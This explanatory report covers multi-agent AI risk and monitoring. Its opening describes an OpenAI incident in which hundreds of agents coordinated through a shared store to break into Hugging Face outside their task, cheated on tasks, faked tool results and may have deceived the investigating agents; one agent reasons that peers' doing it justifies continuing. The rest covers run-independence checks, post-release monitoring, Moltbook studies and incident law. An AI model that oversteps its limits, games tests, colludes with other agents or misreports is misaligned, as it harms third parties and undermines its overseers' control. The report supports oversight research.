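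The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out deliberate deception. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The transcripts were also not fully reliable, since about 7% contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small trials.

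The investigators don't know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, so they can't say what the group would have done with more time. They also studied only agents that had used the board, leaving out tens of thousands of other runs that could show how the same models behaved when they never interacted with another agent.

### An amplified flaw or a new one

The group may have amplified a flaw already present in single agents, and evidence from training supports this reading. OpenAI found that agents had cheated on tasks, probed their surroundings and, in rare cases, improvised ways to communicate, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. Since the incident, OpenAI has built an evaluation of how readily a model breaks into systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products reduced this tendency more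 than a hundredfold. If the tendency depends so strongly on an agent's instructions, a developer can do much to reduce it without studying groups.

The other reading is that the group produced new behavior. No agent had the task of attacking Hugging Face, and the idea came from a search that one agent began and another continued. The rapid rise in participation looks like a cascade, in which each new participant makes the next more likely to join. One agent recognized that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

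A rapid rise doesn't prove that agents were imitating one another, however. Hundreds of similar agents that read about the same useful discovery might each act on it for their own reasons. The high count for information about the scorer fits this explanation. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by running one instance at a time and showing it the discovery either alone or with a record of 300 other agents already using it. If many more instances use the discovery when they see the record, the number of other agents using it affects their choice.

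Both readings seem right about different parts of the case. The willingness to cheat and ignore limits was probably visible in single agents, while the choice of target and the ability to reach it depended on what the group had found. Removing that willingness would probably have prevented this attack. But a developer who had measured only how often one agent cheats could not have predicted from that rate that 700 agents would break into another company.

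The best evidence would come from running the same tasks with the same models and budgets, but with no shared store. OpenAI could do this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company has locked away the research model that did most of the work and would have to bring it back to repeat the test with it.

### Checking that runs are independent

The scores in this evaluation became hard to interpret because the parallel runs were not separate observations, which is how testers usually treat them. An agent that used the board's findings could look more capable than it was, while one that crashed its own run for the group's benefit could look less capable. With a correlation of even 0.1 between their results, the 1,200 agents would provide only about as much information as ten independent runs.

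Before trusting the results, a tester can check whether the runs are independent by listing everything they share, including software stores, caches, accounts and outside websites. One run can then write a harmless marker to each, and a second run can look for it. This catches only the channels on the list. OpenAI closed one route in early July and agents found another, so the check has to continue while the test is running.

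Reading a random sample of transcripts also helps. If 1,200 of 20,000 runs have joined a group, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 90,000 runs, the sample would need to be about 225. But six hours after the main board opened, only 76 agents had posted. Finding one of those among 20,000 runs with the same confidence would require reading nearly 800 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The store's records would have been a much better place to look, because they already held 1,953 messages.

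Finally, a tester can run some tasks one at a time, with a fresh copy of every shared service, and compare the results with those of the parallel runs. A clear difference suggests that the parallel runs are affecting one another. Even without one, some agents may be exchanging messages that don't affect their scores, so the tester should also compare what the agents do.

OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate an incident. It also plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services that high-risk runs share. A company can do this during its own tests because it controls every run and holds every transcript, which will rarely be true after release.

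## Monitoring agents after release

After release, agents belong to thousands of owners, interact with agents that run on other companies' models, and leave records in many places. *Ecosystem monitoring* measures how the deployed agents of many owners behave together. It covers real owners, money and shared systems, whereas simulations and testbeds depend on a designer's guesses about the world. Its main weakness is that it can detect a harmful group effect only after the effect has begun.

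### What an observer would measure

The most basic figure to track is the number of agents active in the same medium at the same time. The number of registered accounts is a poor substitute, since one owner can register thousands of agents that never do anything. An observer also needs to know who interacts with whom, because the number of contacts each agent has can determine whether a post spreads, as the cascade predictions showed.

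The chance that two agents picked at random run on the same model measures how concentrated the agents are on a few models. If four models run 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the agents, that chance is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 42%. A fault in the most-used model would reach 60% of the agents at once.

An observer can estimate how correlated the agents' actions are from daily totals, such as the number of cancelled orders, without reading any messages. The estimate uses the earlier formula for correlated failures in reverse. For a given average, the more the totals vary from day to day, the higher the correlation. The totals don't show whether the agents influenced one another or reacted to the same news.

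Finally, an observer would record which incidents recur. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems propose grouping risks by the structure of the interaction instead of the type of model, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*. The patterns they describe include agents that learn from one another's output until its quality declines, and small groups that gain power over a larger population. Two companies with different models and customers could then recognise that they had suffered the same kind of failure.

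### Who can see what

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model | Requests to its own models | Agents on other models, and most of what customers build around its own |
| Platform, such as a marketplace | What agents do on its site | Their owners' instructions, often the model, and activity elsewhere |
| Deployer | Its own agents' instructions, tools and logs | The inner workings of the agents they deal with |
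| Network company | Traffic to its customers' websites | The purpose of many visits, and private exchanges between agents |

A model's developer has a broader view of released agents than others who monitor them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending an email. Claude rated each call in context and grouped similar calls. The system then dropped any group with too few calls or customers, so that staff could study usage without reading private conversations.

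Claude rated 73% of the calls as having a human involved in some way and 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, though some may have taken place in tests.

These figures describe single actions, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers into one agent's session. It could see 500 copies of Claude each place a bid without knowing that they were bidding against one another. Dropping small groups protects customers' privacy, but it also hides a new pattern while only a few customers show it, which is when it would be easiest to stop.

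Deployers know much more about their own agents, if they have tools to monitor them. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that owners of agents hosted on one service, Agentverse, could read only recent log entries and had no searchable history, no alerts for unexpected behaviour and no summary of an agent's actions across its interactions.

A marketplace operator can map which agents influence which others. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody is in a position to do this on the open internet, because no platform sits between the participants.

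### Counting agents from their traffic

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, reported in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people in web requests. Bots made 57.6% of requests and people made 42.4%, according to IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026). Most bots are not agents, however. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for collecting AI training data.

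Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms is much smaller, but it grew by 7,851% in a year, according to a study by the security company HUMAN Security reported in Fortune (2026). That is a factor of about 80, or a doubling every 58 days if growth was steady. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on more than a quadrillion interactions, but only ones that passed through its own platform. The growth also started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total.

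Websites can't always tell an agent from other visitors. Software can misstate its name when it requests a page, so *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries to identify agents by the technical details of their connections, the timing of their requests and their behaviour on the page. These fingerprints can distinguish one agent product from another, but they may be identical for two owners who use the same product.

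Monitoring results also depend on where the observer looks. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes four months of unsolicited visits to a research site. The visitors included search engines, AI crawlers and security scanners, but none clearly matched any of the agents under study. Agents visit the sites their tasks require, and few tasks would lead to an unknown research site.

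Most deployed agents may not yet deal directly with other agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 92.5% of the deployed agents surveyed mainly served people, and 7.5% served software or other non-human users. But agents that serve people can still work in the same environment, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. A later Anthropic report found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

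### What researchers found on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its public posts gave researchers an unusually good view of many owners' agents in one place, but their counts of its activity differed. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed about 227,000 posts and 447,000 comments from the first fourteen days. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days. They also list another two-week dataset, with 760,000 posts and 3.08 million comments.

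It is also unclear how much of this activity came from agents acting on their own. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, which listed the 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners mentioned earlier. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as one.

Li used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while prompts from a person make the intervals uneven. Li measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average. Gaps of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 hours give a ratio of about 0.05, and gaps of 0.1, 2 and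 9 hours give a ratio above 1.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

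The 15.3% figure is rough. An agent that posts only when something interests it would also post irregularly, and the content of the posts did not independently support the classification. The autonomous share also ranged from 9.2% in one period to 47.9% in another. But Li's broader warning seems sound. The site's most famous episodes, including a religion and manifestos against humanity, looked like emergent group behaviour, but none of the six that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

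Agents mostly affected one another through the site's feed. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and 85.9% of first contacts between agents came from browsing new posts. Brach and colleagues found that the typical post received its first comment after 34 seconds, long before a human moderator could review the post.

Researchers disagree about whether the agents changed one another's behaviour. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on each community's norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little adaptation and no lasting structure of influence, despite more than two million registered agents. The studies measured different things, and people may have been prompting many of the accounts in both.

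### Identifiers, shared logs and pooled totals

An agent identifier is a credential that ties an agent's actions to an accountable owner. Reliable identifiers would have shown Moltbook's visitors how few owners were behind its accounts. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that made secure connections nearly universal on websites. People who run agents on their own computers have no obvious issuer, and nobody can make them get a credential. Measuring concentration among models would also require identifiers to name the model and its version, which some companies would rather keep secret.

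Shared identifiers let investigators connect logs kept by different agents' owners. Suppose a travel agent asks a booking agent for a room, the booking agent asks a payment agent to charge for it, and the wrong customer pays. Each owner's log may show one normal request. If all three logs carry the same reference number, an investigator can join them and find where the customer's name changed. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes binding every request and transaction to a verifiable identity so that responsibility can be traced through a long chain of delegation.

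A shared log would also collect secrets in one place. Wiz could read 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents through a single misconfigured database, and some of the messages contained passwords to other services. A log that covered hundreds of companies would attract far more thieves. The log would also show each company's rivals how many customers it has and what they buy.

Companies can pool some figures without sharing the records behind them. Suppose the agents of three companies cancelled 40, 70 and 90 orders. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 500 for the first and second companies, 300 for the first and third, and 200 for the second and third, the companies publish 840, −230 and −410. These add up to the true total of 200, but none of them reveals its company's figure.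 Daily totals like this would be enough to track growth and correlation across the three companies, but they wouldn't show which agents interact with each other. Reid and colleagues describe such methods for agents as at an early stage.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties. Under *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, with an outer limit of 15 days. A guide by Standard Intelligence lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

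The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Authorities will therefore probably receive few such reports before those dates.

The article fits group effects badly because it requires a link between an incident and a particular AI system. Draft guidance from the European Commission also ties an incident to one system. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains that the guidance generally treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. In the retry example, the service fails even though no agent deviates from its design.

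Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. But each provider does this for its own product, and the article gives it no right to see other owners' logs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for relying largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, and argues that regulators need an ongoing view of how agents behave.

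Outside the EU, a California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It too focuses on what a single developer's model does. None of these laws requires the owners of different agents to jointly monitor how their agents interact.

*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a non-binding September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, proposes ways to fill part of this gap. It came out of a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The foundation says 40 experts took part. The memo recommends standard agent identifiers and model registries, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and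 insurance rules. Under the proposal, people would report incidents before they grow into wider failures, whereas reporting under Article 73 begins with serious harm.

### Acting after the threshold

If the number of agents in a market doubles every 60 days, and people need 30 days to notice a problem, agree on its cause and change something, the population will have grown by a factor of 2^(30/60), or about 1.4, by the time they act. Both periods are plausible. HUMAN Security's figures imply that agent traffic doubles about every 58 days, and at OpenAI, ten weeks passed between an agent's note in the package store on 12 May and the discovery of the source of the Hugging Face attack.

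The damage from being 1.4 times over a threshold depends on the system. Suppose the number of agents in the retry example doubles every 60 days, and refusing a request again takes a fifth of the effort of answering one:

| Time | Agents | Tasks completed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the limit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Just after the limit | 1,000 | 430 |
| 8 days later | 1,100 | 250 |
| 19 days later | 1,250 | 0 |
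| 30 days later | 1,414 | 0 |

At 1,250 agents, the service uses all its capacity to refuse the 5,000 requests that arrive each minute. The operators respond on day 30, after eleven days of complete failure.

Operators who know the limit can act before the population reaches it. If the limit is 1,000 agents and the population grows 41% in 30 days, an alarm at about 700 agents gives them 30 days' warning. If the true limit could be 20% lower than their estimate, the alarm should be set at about 570. Someone has to estimate the limit before the population reaches it, by calculation or by staged tests. Operators can then monitor how close the population is to that estimate.

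Operators can also reduce the overshoot by responding faster or slowing the population's growth. If an automatic response takes effect within a day, the population overshoots the limit by about 1%. If the population doubles every 240 days and the response takes 30 days, the overshoot is 9%.

Neither measure helps much when a developer replaces a model and every agent changes at once. Releasing the new version to a few agents at a time gives some protection, but small stages can miss a threshold. For example, a group that changes its behaviour only when 15% of its members run the new version will look normal at 1% and 5%.

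### Effects that outlast their cause

Cutting the number of agents back to its earlier level may not undo the effect. The service in the example fails at 1,000 agents, but once overloaded it recovers only when fewer than about 880 are left. An operator with 1,414 agents would have to switch off nearly 40% of them or change how the agents retry. Some simulated groups also kept a new convention after researchers removed the agents that imposed it.

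Agents can also leave lasting traces in the environment they share. Reid and colleagues describe colluding agents that shape reputation scores, tool registries and norms until newcomers treat the result as normal, and the pattern can then persist after those agents are gone.

On Moltbook, Brach and colleagues found agents posting passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases on public pages. Removing the agents would not retrieve those secrets from anyone who had copied them. The researchers also trained a language model on Moltbook posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.37 to 0.19. Training on an equal amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 0.21, so the agents' writing was not much worse than people's by this measure. But once a company has trained a model on the agents' posts, removing the agents does not change the model.

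### Finding the cause

Switching off any one of the 1,414 agents would make no visible difference to the service, so no owner can find the cause in its own agent. Reid and colleagues describe harms that result from many actions that are each reasonable on their own, so a victim has no decisive contributor to hold responsible.

A platform can check whether agents are copying one another by hiding vote counts from some of them, as a tester would in a testbed. It should hide the counts from whole communities chosen at random and compare those with the rest, because agents chosen individually from one big community still read posts by agents that can see the votes. Moltbook had 3,628 communities, but Brach and colleagues found that a single one held 68% of the posts, which would have left few useful comparisons. Agentverse offered its users no tools for comparing versions of an agent.

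These experiments need the platform's cooperation. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026). Outside researchers' access now depends on what Meta keeps public.

### Problems that early correction can fix

Many group effects begin small, and monitoring can catch them while they are easy to fix. Moltbook is again the clearest example. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments there, often within a second of one another. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. The platform's own records were enough to identify the accounts, without any test before release.

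Those accounts were easy to find because there were only four and their timing was unusual. Ten thousand accounts that each behaved normally could have had the same combined effect without standing out. Early correction works best when the effect grows gradually, as waiting times do on a shared service, and when one operator can both see the problem and stop it.

When a failure crosses several platforms, there may be no single operator able to halt the agents. Reid and colleagues see stock exchange circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, as the model for agents. But a halt would have to cover platforms run by different companies, and the researchers find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.
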